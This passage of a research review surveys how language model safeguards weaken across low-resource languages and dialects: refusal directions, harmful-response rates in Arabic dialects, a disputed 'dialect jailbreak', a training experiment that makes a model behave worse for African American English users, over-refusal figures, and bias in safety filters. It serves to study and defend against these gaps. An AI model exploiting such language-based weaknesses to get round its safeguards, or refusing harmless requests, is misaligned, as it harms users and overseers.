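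The researchers also report that the repair did not lower the models' scores on a multilingual knowledge test. This is weak reassurance, because the test has four options per question and the models were already scoring close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen, for example, scored between 26% and 28% in the four languages tested.

In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless, which better calibration might fix. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had labelled harmful and the system had boosted, but the model still did not refuse. Results were especially bad in Amharic, where the classifier identified 83.6% of the harmful prompts, yet 52.1% of all harmful prompts were boosted but not refused. Poor Amharic may be part of the reason, as poor Somali was in Dahir's test.

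### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that refusal directions are practically interchangeable between languages in which a model refuses reliably. Only one of the study's 14 languages, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

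| Language | Harmful prompts the model complied with | Separation of harmful and harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

"Complied" here means only that the model did not refuse, so the figures include useless replies. In Belarusian, for example, the harmful-response rate was about 16%, compared with 24.7% in the table.

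The right-hand column is a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when prompts lie closer to their own group than to the other one. The low scores for Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir are compatible with the high AUC values of Aziz and colleagues. A silhouette score uses all the activations at once, including many unrelated to harm, while AUC measures separation along a single direction. Two groups can overlap heavily in the full space and still separate well along one line through it.

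Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B refused 67% of harmful Persian prompts, while the 14B model refused 8% of the Tajik ones. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a closely related language with plenty of training text does not help much when the script differs. Belarusian shares an alphabet and much of its vocabulary with Russian, and the 14B model handled it far better than Tajik.

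Ivanova found that languages share a refusal direction to different degrees. Strengthening the English direction cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The English direction therefore affects refusals even in languages where the model otherwise rarely refuses.

Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts were much less effective. Interfering with the Tajik direction still raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, so Ivanova's conclusion that these directions do not reliably affect refusals in any language is too strong for Tajik. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English. The test could not have shown much in Tajik itself, because the model was already complying with 92% of the prompts.

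The signal may also sit at a different layer in each language. Ivanova took the directions from layer 30, where the Bashkir and English ones were unrelated. The Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. A study that measures every language at the layer that suits English will tend to underestimate the signal in the others.

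These results come from one model and machine-translated prompts. Ivanova lacked native knowledge of the three languages tested, checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and considers the Bashkir check the least reliable. If a translation lost the harmful part of a request, the model was right not to refuse it.

### A weak signal or a missing one?

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, provide the strongest evidence against Aziz and colleagues. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English gap between harmful and harmless scores remains in each language. For example, if the gap shrank from 5.0 in English to 2.1 in another language, 42% would remain. In nearly all the actual results, less than 10% remained. The exception was Swahili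 in Llama, at about 27%.

A small gap can still separate prompts well if the scores within each group are tightly bunched, so most of these results are compatible with a high AUC. The negative gaps are harder to reconcile with one. For Amharic in Llama the gap was −7.4%, meaning harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones, yet Aziz and colleagues found the two separable for Amharic in a Llama model of similar size. The studies used different prompts and layers, and one derived its direction from English alone while the other pooled ten languages. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

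Native speakers who examined the replies for Oppong and colleagues found many in which the model had not understood the prompt. Models copied the prompt back, corrupted the Amharic script and, in Twi, inserted Bible verses. But Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it had clearly understood what that user wanted.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the harm signal is weak rather than missing, at least in languages that the model handles tolerably. Boosting the signal produces refusals, which shows that the later steps work when the signal is strong enough, but not that the model had fully recognised the harm beforehand. The name "action failure" is therefore slightly misleading, because the model seems to register the harm too weakly to act on it, which is partly a failure of recognition.

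This account fits Gemma best, since Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili prompts before the repair and 96.7% after. It fits Qwen in Amharic poorly, and the evidence for Bashkir and Tajik is mixed. Neither Aziz and colleagues nor Ivanova tested whether the models understood the prompts, so it is unknown how many of the low-scoring prompts the models did not understand.

### Training that narrows the gap

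Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation in *LASA*. They found that a model's early and late layers group prompts by language, while its middle layers group them by meaning. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the same harmful question is represented in nearly the same way in English, Swahili and Bengali. The researchers argue that ordinary safety training misses this shared representation and ties refusals to the languages in the training data.

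Their method adds a small classifier that uses the model's middle layer to detect harm, then trains the model to use the classifier's output when it answers. They trained only on English, Chinese and Korean and tested on ten languages. Llama's average harmful-response rate fell from 24.7% to 2.8%. When the classifier used the last layer instead, the average was 8.0%, which supports the claim that the middle layers matter.

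Ordinary training transfers poorly to Swahili. On one test set, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 56% of the Swahili prompts. Six standard training methods, using the same three languages, cut the rate of harmful answers to 2% or less in English but left it between 44% and 57% in Swahili. LASA cut the Swahili rate to 13%. The classifier was more accurate in Swahili for Qwen models that scored higher on knowledge tests in Swahili, so comprehension still limits what LASA can do.

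A more direct approach is to include more languages in the safety training data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) compared English-only safety training with training balanced across 12 European languages. The starting models were versions of Llama whose refusals others had already disabled, so later refusals came mostly from the new training. In six less-resourced languages, including Slovenian and Latvian, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 9.1% of harmful prompts after English-only training and 0.8% after balanced training.

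The paper concludes that English alone is not enough, but the 8-billion-parameter model did better with English alone (3.3%) than with the balanced set (6.0%). The balanced set also had twelve times as many examples, so the larger model may have gained as much from the number of examples as from the languages.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, worked on a larger scale, with training data in 44 languages. They replaced the dangerous phrases in English prompts with labelled blanks, translated these templates and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms, so the harmless prompts closely resemble the harmful ones. They trained each model first on example answers and then on comparisons between better and worse answers. The table shows average results on prompts in up to 60 languages, plus results on a test of school mathematics.

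| Model | Harmful-response rate | Harmless requests refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |

Harmful answers fell in all four models, and fell almost as much in languages outside the training data as in those it included. But Olmo's false refusals rose sevenfold, and all four models got worse at mathematics. The false-refusal figures are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

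Teaching a model a new language can also weaken its safeguards. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which further training on new languages reduced safety even when all the training text was harmless. A developer who adapts an open model to Hausa or Twi would therefore need to repeat the safety tests in both English and the new language.

### Do these findings apply to the strongest models?

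Computing a harm score requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on Claude, GPT or Gemini. The models in the two main studies have 7 to 14 billion parameters and are several generations old. The studies' specific figures, such as 92% for Tajik, are weak evidence about current closed models.

Newer open-weight models suggest that the safety gap between English and other languages is avoidable. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 0.5% of their English prompts and 0.4% of the translated ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did about as well but refused 31.8% of harmless requests. Olmo-3.1-32B, which is larger than either, gave harmful answers to 0% of the English prompts and 13.7% of the translated ones. Size alone evidently does not close the gap, and how the developer trains the model probably matters more.

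For closed models, the only evidence is their replies. Nawal and colleagues audited cases in which a model received a harmful request and did not try to use a tool. Four closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused in all 234 cases in Lao and all 192 in Haitian Creole. The open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters refused in 65.5% of their Lao cases and 54.1% of their Haitian Creole cases, and many of their other replies showed that they had not understood the request or could not answer in the language. The audit leaves out cases in which a model used the tool, so it makes every model look somewhat safer than it is.

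Poor comprehension therefore probably explains little of any remaining gap in the strongest models. Their signal that a request is harmful could still be weak in some languages, because a model can learn a language well from ordinary text without seeing any safety examples in it.

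## Does writing in a dialect change what a model refuses?

Testing dialects makes it easier to tell weak safeguards from poor comprehension. A model trained mostly on standard English can usually follow a request in African American English. A model that knows Modern Standard Arabic, the form used in news and official writing, can follow much of a request in Egyptian Arabic. If a model still responds differently when the same request is written in dialect, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation than it was for Somali or Tajik.

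The evidence is uneven and covers few dialects. Researchers have tested harmless requests in African American English and in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, but the largest test of harmful requests is in Arabic.

### Dialect prejudice

A dialect can change how a model judges a writer, even when the model understands the text. *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared the traits that language models assigned to writers of African American English and of standard American English. The models linked African American English with words such as "dirty" and "lazy", but were comparatively positive about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race openly. The contrast was strongest in the newest models of the time, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training seems to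 have suppressed prejudice against African Americans when they are named, but not prejudice against their dialect.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same prejudice in newer models. Three models rated 2,019 tweets in African American English, and standard versions of them written by crowd workers, from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and aggression. When DeepSeek-V3 compared the two versions side by side, it gave the standard ones an average of 3.3 for articulation and the African American English ones 1.8. Spelling may explain some of this gap. One tweet begins "He up stairs right now" and ends "nite nite", and its standard version corrects the spelling and punctuation as well as adding "is".

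This study found little sign that models refuse more often because they associate a dialect with aggression and suspect bad intent. Llama-3.1-8B declined to rate 42% of the tweets in African American English and 39% of those in standard English, usually citing a policy against profiling or judging people. The other two models almost never declined, although they rated African American English lower on most traits. The instructions were in standard English and the tweets were only material to rate, so the study did not test requests written in dialect.

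### The "dialect jailbreak"

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) put the dialect into the instruction itself and concluded that dialect works as a "jailbreak". They reported a 99.88% fall in the odds of refusal, but this figure compares prompts that state the user's identity with prompts that do not. A third of the prompts in the second group are in standard English, so the figure does not isolate the effect of switching from standard English to a dialect.

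The test used 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B had to respond to each in one sentence. The researchers used six versions of the instruction, which produced more than 24,000 responses. Three versions described the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other three gave no biography and were written in plain standard English, African American English or Singlish. The African American English instruction starts "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The sentence openings were always in standard English, and none of the tasks was harmful.

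Qwen never refused, so all the refusal results come from Gemma. Each row covers 2,201 responses.

| Instruction | All refusals | Refusal rate (harmless requests) | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, "Black" | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |
| Standard English, "White" | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
| Standard English, "Singaporean" | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |
| Standard English, no biography | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
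| African American English | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singlish | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |

The 99.88% figure comes from comparing the last three rows with the first three. Removing the White user's biography cut the refusal rate from 20.7% to 4.5% without any use of dialect. Replacing the Black user's biography with African American English cut it from 28.9% to 5.4%. Both rates fell by about four fifths, so most of the supposed effect of dialect comes from leaving out the biography.

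The plain standard-English instruction is the right comparison for the two dialects. African American English produced 19 more refusals than that instruction did in 2,201 responses. The difference is small enough to be chance, and a jailbreak would have reduced refusals.

The reported 99.88% fall in the odds of refusal also depends on the statistical method. The odds are the number of refusals divided by the number of other responses. In the totals, they fell by 87%, from 1,506 to 5,097 (about 0.30) with a biography to 237 to 6,366 (about 0.04) without one. The 99.88% comes from a regression that gives each sentence opening its own baseline and estimates the change for a single opening. Some openings led to refusals far more often than others, which makes the estimated change for one opening much larger than the change in the totals. Both calculations are valid, but the 99.88% is easy to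 misread as the share of refusals that disappeared.

Most of these refusals also had little to do with safety. Of the 1,743, 1,705 (97.8%) were requests for clarification, such as telling the user to provide the full prompt. That is a reasonable reply to half a sentence, but Haq and Saldías count it as a refusal because the user did not get the requested sentence. Their concern about the burden on users is fair, since these requests were more common when the user was Black than when he was White. This pattern fits earlier work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues on stated biographies. However, only 38 of Gemma's 13,206 responses were outright refusals, too few to show whether dialect affects its safeguards.

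Singlish is a real exception, because 0.8% is too far below 4.5% to be chance. The cause may be the dialect or the wording of the instruction, which asks for a "one short sentence answer" and may have made it clearer that Gemma should just write something. The test used only one instruction per dialect, so it cannot separate the two causes. The researchers drafted the dialect instructions with a language model and checked them against linguistic references, not with native speakers.

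Haq and Saldías also argue that dialect speakers get less sanitised answers. They used a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to portray people negatively, and corrected for the tone of the original Wikipedia text. The score was 0.006 higher for African American English and 0.016 higher for Singlish than for the plain instruction. Differences this small only weakly support the claim that dialect speakers face a more hostile service. Haq and Saldías say future work should test whether the effect extends to malicious requests.

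Writing harmless requests in African American English barely changed the refusal rate, and writing them in Singlish lowered it. Both results come from one model and a task in which most refusals were requests for clarification.

### Harmful requests in six varieties of Arabic

The strongest evidence on harmful requests comes from *SalamahBench*, by Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026). They gathered harmful prompts from existing test sets, including HarmBench and AdvBench, and put them into Modern Standard Arabic. Human reviewers confirmed that each prompt was harmful and checked its category. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then translated the 8,270 prompts into Saudi, Moroccan, Syrian, Lebanese and Egyptian Arabic, for a total of 49,620 paired prompts.

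The main test covered three Arabic-focused models, ALLaM 2 (7 billion parameters), Fanar 2 (27 billion) and Karnak 1 (41 billion), and one general multilingual model, Qwen 3.8 (27 billion). A safety filter called Qwen3Guard labelled each reply safe, controversial or unsafe. The researchers counted controversial and unsafe replies as harmful, so their harmful-response rates include borderline cases.

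They defined two measures of how the rate changes with dialect. Both start from the harmful-response rate in each of eleven categories of harm, such as violent crime, privacy and hate speech. Averaging the eleven rates gives $\bar r$, in which every category has equal weight however many prompts it contains. Dialect Shift (DS) is the average in a dialect minus the average in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA):

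$$\text{DS}=\bar r_{\text{dialect}}-\bar r_{\text{MSA}}$$

ALLaM's average was 7.4% in Modern Standard Arabic and 8.3% in Moroccan, so its Dialect Shift for Moroccan is +0.9 percentage points. A positive value means more harmful answers in the dialect.

An average can hide categories that move in different directions. Category-Specific Dialect Deviation (CSDD) takes the change in one category, $c$, and subtracts the model's Dialect Shift:

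$$\text{CSDD}_c=(r_{c,\text{dialect}}-r_{c,\text{MSA}})-\text{DS}$$

On requests that would infringe intellectual property, ALLaM's harmful-response rate rose 17.5 points, from 22.9% in Modern Standard Arabic to 40.4% in Moroccan Arabic. That is 16.6 points more than the model's average increase of 0.9 points.

A category can get worse and still have a negative deviation. Karnak's rate for intellectual property rose from 62.7% to 63.9% in Saudi Arabic, but the deviation was −1.4 because the model's average across all categories rose by 2.6 points. Readers therefore need the underlying rates to tell whether a category improved.

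| Model | Average harmful-response rate, Modern Standard Arabic | Range over five dialects | Range of Dialect Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 5.8% to 8.3% | −1.6 to +0.9 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.5% to 13.6% | +1.1 to +2.2 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 24.1% to 26.6% | +2.6 to +5.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 1.3% | 3.4% to 5.9% | +2.0 to +4.6 |

Karnak and Qwen gave more harmful answers in all five dialects, and every increase was statistically significant. Fanar's rate of harmful answers also rose in all five, but only the Saudi and Lebanese increases remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. ALLaM's average change of −0.8 points is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither is the Moroccan increase in the worked example.

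Qwen was by far the safest of the four models in every variety of Arabic, but its average harmful-response rate was still about two and a half to four and a half times as high in the dialects as in Modern Standard Arabic.

More than half of Qwen's average Dialect Shift comes from one category, intellectual property, where its rate rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%. The average weights eleven categories equally, so this one counts for an eleventh of it despite having only about 170 prompts. When each prompt counts equally instead, Qwen's rate rose from 1.4% to between 2.5% and 3.6%.

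Karnak's results are more serious. Its rate on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was already 42.9% in Modern Standard Arabic, and it rose to between 50.2% and 59.3% in the dialects. ALLaM's rate on the same requests fell from 19.5% to an average of 11.4%, so dialect has no uniform effect even on the most dangerous requests. Without this category, ALLaM's average shift would be about zero.

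### Can the test detect such small shifts?

Shifts of one to five points are small compared with the judge's error rate. Two human experts labelled 1,440 replies, with a third settling disagreements, and Qwen3Guard matched the final labels on 84.7%. But the judge's errors would create a false Dialect Shift only if they were more common for some varieties of prompt than for others. The humans found that 98.5% of the replies were in Modern Standard Arabic, whatever variety the prompt used. Qwen3Guard was therefore reading nearly the same kind of Arabic throughout, which makes a false shift less likely. (It also means that someone who writes to these models in Moroccan will usually get a formal reply.)

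The measured size of the effect still depends on which model judges the replies. Qwen's harmful-response rate for Moroccan prompts was 3.6% according to Qwen3Guard, 3.0% according to Llama Guard 4 and 0.5% according to PolyGuard, which gave a higher rate for Modern Standard Arabic. The researchers had good reason to prefer Qwen3Guard, since it caught 89% of the replies that humans had marked unsafe, while PolyGuard caught under 7%. Filters can also misjudge text because it is in dialect, which matters more when they screen users' requests.

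The translations are a bigger weakness, because native speakers have audited only 120 of them, all Egyptian. If Gemini made some Moroccan requests milder or more explicit than the originals, the models' answers could change for that reason alone. A native speaker should check results like ALLaM's large Moroccan increase on intellectual property before anyone relies on them.

Neither measure includes a comprehension check, so ALLaM's lower rates in the Saudi and Egyptian dialects could reflect greater caution or poorer understanding. The increases in Fanar, Karnak and Qwen are harder to explain by poor understanding, because a model that misunderstands requests would normally give fewer harmful answers.

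These results concern harmful answers, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals. Across all six varieties combined, ALLaM refused 80% of the harmful prompts, Fanar 69% and Karnak 58%. These figures are rough because Qwen3Guard's refusal labels matched the human labels on only 72.6% of replies. Abdelnasser and colleagues do not use refusals as a primary measure of safety, because a model that refuses often is not necessarily safe.

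### Native-written prompts and lower rates

*ArabicDialectSafety*, by Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026), avoids the translation problem because teams of native speakers wrote its 24,051 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic. The researchers mainly tested classifiers that detect harmful text, but they also gave 500 of the prompts to seven models and had GPT-5.2 judge the replies.

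The models gave few unsafe answers. The rate was 4.6% for GPT-4o-mini, 2.0% for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.6% for Claude 3 Haiku and 1.0% for Fanar 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave three unsafe answers (0.6%) and Qwen3.6-plus gave one (0.2%).

These rates could hide differences between dialects, even though they look better than Karnak's, because they pool all the varieties in the sample. Those include Modern Standard Arabic, which makes up 48% of the full dataset. A model could have given all its unsafe answers to Moroccan prompts and still have a low overall rate.

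The rates are probably also too low, because GPT-5.2, the judge, tended to miss unsafe replies. A human relabelled 242 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 77.7% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.44, which is only moderate agreement (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). With this much disagreement, a difference between 0.2% and 2% is weak evidence of which model is safer.

Fanar's results show how much the choice of prompts and judge matters. Its unsafe rate was 1.0% here but 9.2% over all the prompts and varieties in *SalamahBench*. The second figure falls to 4.2% if it includes only the replies that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe, not those it labelled controversial. The rest of the gap could come from harder prompts, a stricter judge or both. *SalamahBench* is better evidence on the effect of dialect, despite its translations, because it compares the same request across varieties.

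### Does the pattern hold in English?

Tests of harmful input in varieties of English are smaller and less direct. Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, gave six models a hateful remark in English or Singlish and asked them to write the other person's reply. A safe model should object or decline. The table shows how often the reply was hateful.

| Model | English | Singlish |
|---|---|---|
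| SEA-LION | 0.31% | 0.09% |
| SeaLLM | 2.89% | 8.82% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.22% | 0.43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00% | 2.42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35% | 0.69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00% | 0.09% |

Five of the six models did worse in Singlish, but in three of those the increase was under half a percentage point. The largest increase was in SeaLLM, which its developers tuned for Southeast Asian languages. Under deliberate attack, SEA-LION's rate rose to 8.8% in English and 26.4% in Singlish. The English set had 2,563 remarks and the Singlish set 2,314, so the two are not perfectly matched. GPT-4o mini was both the judge and one of the models tested.

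Nigerian Pidgin is a useful comparison, although it is an English-based creole and not a dialect of English. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that six models combined refused 52% of harmful instructions in both English and Pidgin, and gave harmful answers to 27% in both. On prompts about political manipulation, refusals fell from 40% in English to 32% in Pidgin. One possible reason is that explicit instructions to do harm contain warning signs that remain in Pidgin, while political manipulation is harder to recognise from its wording. Qwen's results in Arabic fit this explanation, since its largest increase was on intellectual property, but Karnak's results on weapons do not.

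The most direct evidence on African American English is *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. It used a few prompts in standard English, including one asking for an easy way to make money fast, and GPT-5.1's rewrites of them in African American English. Qwen2.5-14B answered each version ten times, and GPT-4o scored how well the answers fitted human values. The scores were nearly identical in the two dialects. The result is preliminary because the experiment covered one model and a handful of prompts, most of which did not ask for anything plainly harmful.

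The author then trained the model on bad medical advice for users who wrote in African American English and on good advice for everyone else. The resulting model behaved much worse when prompted in African American English, even on prompts unrelated to medicine. Models can evidently learn from their training data to behave differently depending on dialect, but the unmodified Qwen model showed no sign of doing so.

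On balance, the evidence suggests that writing harmful requests in dialect slightly weakens safeguards in most models tested. In Arabic, three of the four models gave harmful answers more often in dialect, with average rates one to five points higher, while the fourth showed no clear change. These increases are far smaller than the drops in refusals between English and low-resource languages. It is less certain whether they come from fewer refusals or from less careful answers. The one direct comparison of refusals, in Pidgin, found no change for explicit instructions. None of these studies tested plainly harmful requests written by speakers of African American English.

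There is even less evidence on harmless requests. Gemma's results suggest little or no change in refusals for African American English and fewer refusals for Singlish. The Arabic model tests used only harmful prompts, so they cannot show whether ordinary questions in Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic are wrongly refused more often.

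## Do safety filters judge dialects and languages alike?

A safety filter may block a request written in dialect even when the model would have answered it. A filter can fail by flagging harmless text (a false alarm) or by letting harmful text through. Most filters learn from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. If the labellers mistake a dialect for aggression, the filter learns to make the same mistake.

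Researchers found unequal treatment in hate-speech classifiers before chatbots were in wide use, and the evidence from those older systems is strong. The evidence on current filters is more mixed. The largest dialect test relies on machine-written dialect, and the most detailed test across languages covers hate speech rather than requests to an AI model.

### Tweets in African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two sets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled. They used software to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English or in the English typical of white users. In the smaller set, the workers had more often called a tweet offensive when the software rated it more likely to be in African American English (a correlation of 0.42).

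The researchers then trained a classifier on each set. The classifier trained on the smaller set wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The crowd workers had not labelled these tweets offensive, so the classifier's false alarms were in addition to any in the workers' labels. It missed 7.9% of the offensive or hateful tweets in white-aligned English, but only 1.1% of those in African American English.

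On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, the classifiers were about twice as likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African American English. In a third collection, where users had reported their own race, one classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive. Both comparisons depend on the assumption that the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups, which the paper states but does not test. The 46.3% figure depends less on that assumption because it counts only tweets that people had judged inoffensive.

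Some of the bias arose because labellers did not know a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of those in African American English could offend someone. For the same tweets, the figure fell to 33.1% when the researchers told workers the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may simply have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

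In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets, so it was not limited to one set of labels. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxicity while ignoring signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false alarms and barely affected the detection of hate speech.

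Newer language classifiers still have this problem. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested systems that detect emotions in text. One of them, SpanEmo, had a false-alarm rate of 25% on texts with few features of African American English and 60% on texts with many. The best-performing systems also wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in African American English, and joy less often. A safety filter that treats anger as a warning sign could make similar errors, although the systems tested were not safety filters.

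### Filters for image generators

The largest recent test of dialect and safety filters, *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), covers software that makes images from written descriptions. It started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in African American English, Chicano English (a variety influenced by Spanish), Singlish, Indian English and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with a standard version.

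The researchers ran the prompts through three text-only filters. NSFW-T is a small open classifier, LatentGuard compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts, and the OpenAI Moderation API is a commercial service. The table gives the share of prompts that two of the filters flagged.

| Variety of English | Harmless flagged, NSFW-T | Harmful flagged, NSFW-T | Harmful flagged, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
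| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 28.2% |
| Singlish | 21.3% | 74.1% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 25.4% |

The NSFW-T filter gave a toxicity score of 0.07 to the standard version of a harmless prompt describing a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. The African American English version, which has the laptop "sittin' on them wrinkled sheets", scored 0.69, above the 0.5 threshold for flagging a prompt.

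For African American English, NSFW-T flagged about 16 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and about 17 points more of the harmless ones, so it was no better at telling them apart and in effect applied a stricter cut-off to the dialect. The result was worse for Chicano English, where false alarms rose by 28 points while detection of harmful prompts rose by less than 5. But false alarms hardly changed for Indian English and fell by about half for Jamaican English.

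OpenAI's filter flagged no more than 0.25% of harmless prompts in any variety, but it missed many harmful ones, especially in Jamaican and African American English. Its detection rate was low even in standard English, partly because more than a third of the "harmful" prompts are about cartoon characters, logos, political figures or political metaphors, which a general moderation service may not be meant to block.

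LatentGuard protected better against harmful prompts in African American English than in standard English, flagging 52.4% of them compared with 37.3%. Kim and colleagues also criticise this as "over-flagging", though a filter should flag harmful prompts. The false alarm rate was also higher in African American English, at 8.1% compared with 3.8%.

Filters that alter the image instead of blocking the prompt can also fail users who make harmless requests. PromptGuard, for example, adds a learned safety signal to the text before the generator processes it. It moved the image noticeably away from the harmless request in about 20% of cases in standard English and 40% to 50% in the five dialects. Indian English was affected too, although NSFW-T had treated it like standard English. These figures come from an automated similarity score, which cannot distinguish censorship from an ordinary drop in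 image quality. With Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image while it forms, the rate stayed below 1% in every variety.

### Typing errors as a control

NSFW-T might react to any unusual spelling, in which case its false alarms would have little to do with dialect. To test this, Kim and colleagues compared the dialect prompts with standard prompts containing random letter errors. They used CLIP, a model that converts texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. They measured how much each dialect prompt's list differed from that of its standard original, then added errors to the original until its list had changed by the same amount.

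For a harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard, the African American English and misspelled versions were about equally similar to the original (0.76 and 0.75). But NSFW-T scored the African American English version at 0.92, compared with 0.04 for the misspelled version and 0.05 for the original.

The researchers subtract the effect of the typing errors from the effect of the dialect. If $r$ is the share of prompts that a filter flags, then

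$$\text{bias gap}=(r_{\text{dialect}}-r_{\text{standard}})-(r_{\text{typos}}-r_{\text{standard}})$$

NSFW-T's rate for harmless prompts rose by 28.17 points when they were written in Chicano English and fell by 0.12 points when they contained typing errors instead, a bias gap of 28.29 points. Unusual spelling in general therefore explains none of the increase.

The same control weakens the result for OpenAI's filter. Its detection of harmful prompts fell by 4.6 points in Jamaican English, but equally large typing errors lowered it by 2.8 points, leaving a gap of 1.8 points. The gap in African American English was about 2 points. These differences are real but small, far below the changes in NSFW-T.

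The control changes the text as much as dialect rewriting does, but in a different way. Random errors can break up the words that a filter responds to, as when "grotesque" becomes "grotgsque", while dialect rewriting leaves most such words intact and adds new ones. In GPT-5.4's version of the skateboard prompt, the boy is "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and NSFW-T may have reacted to the word "sick" rather than to any feature of African American English grammar.

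No native speaker checked the rewritten prompts, which is the study's main weakness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated them back into standard English, and an automated evaluator judged that 98.5% had kept the original content. This is good evidence that the meaning survived, but it doesn't show that anyone would write this way, because an exaggerated or stereotyped version would also translate back into standard English.

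OpenAI's filter also missed more harmful prompts in dialects of other languages. It flagged 31.9% of harmful prompts in Standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic but 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. Its false alarms did not change significantly in either language. These prompts were also machine-written.

### Retraining a filter on more dialect

Kim and colleagues also tried to reproduce the bias and then remove it. They retrained DistilBERT, the small language model on which NSFW-T is built, with different shares of standard English in the training prompts. They kept the total number of prompts fixed and repeated each run ten times. In the table, the worst-served group is the combination of English variety and label (for example, harmless prompts in Chicano English) with the lowest accuracy.

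| Standard English in the training data | Accuracy, worst-served group | Average difference in false alarms from standard English |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| One sixth (all six varieties equal) | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

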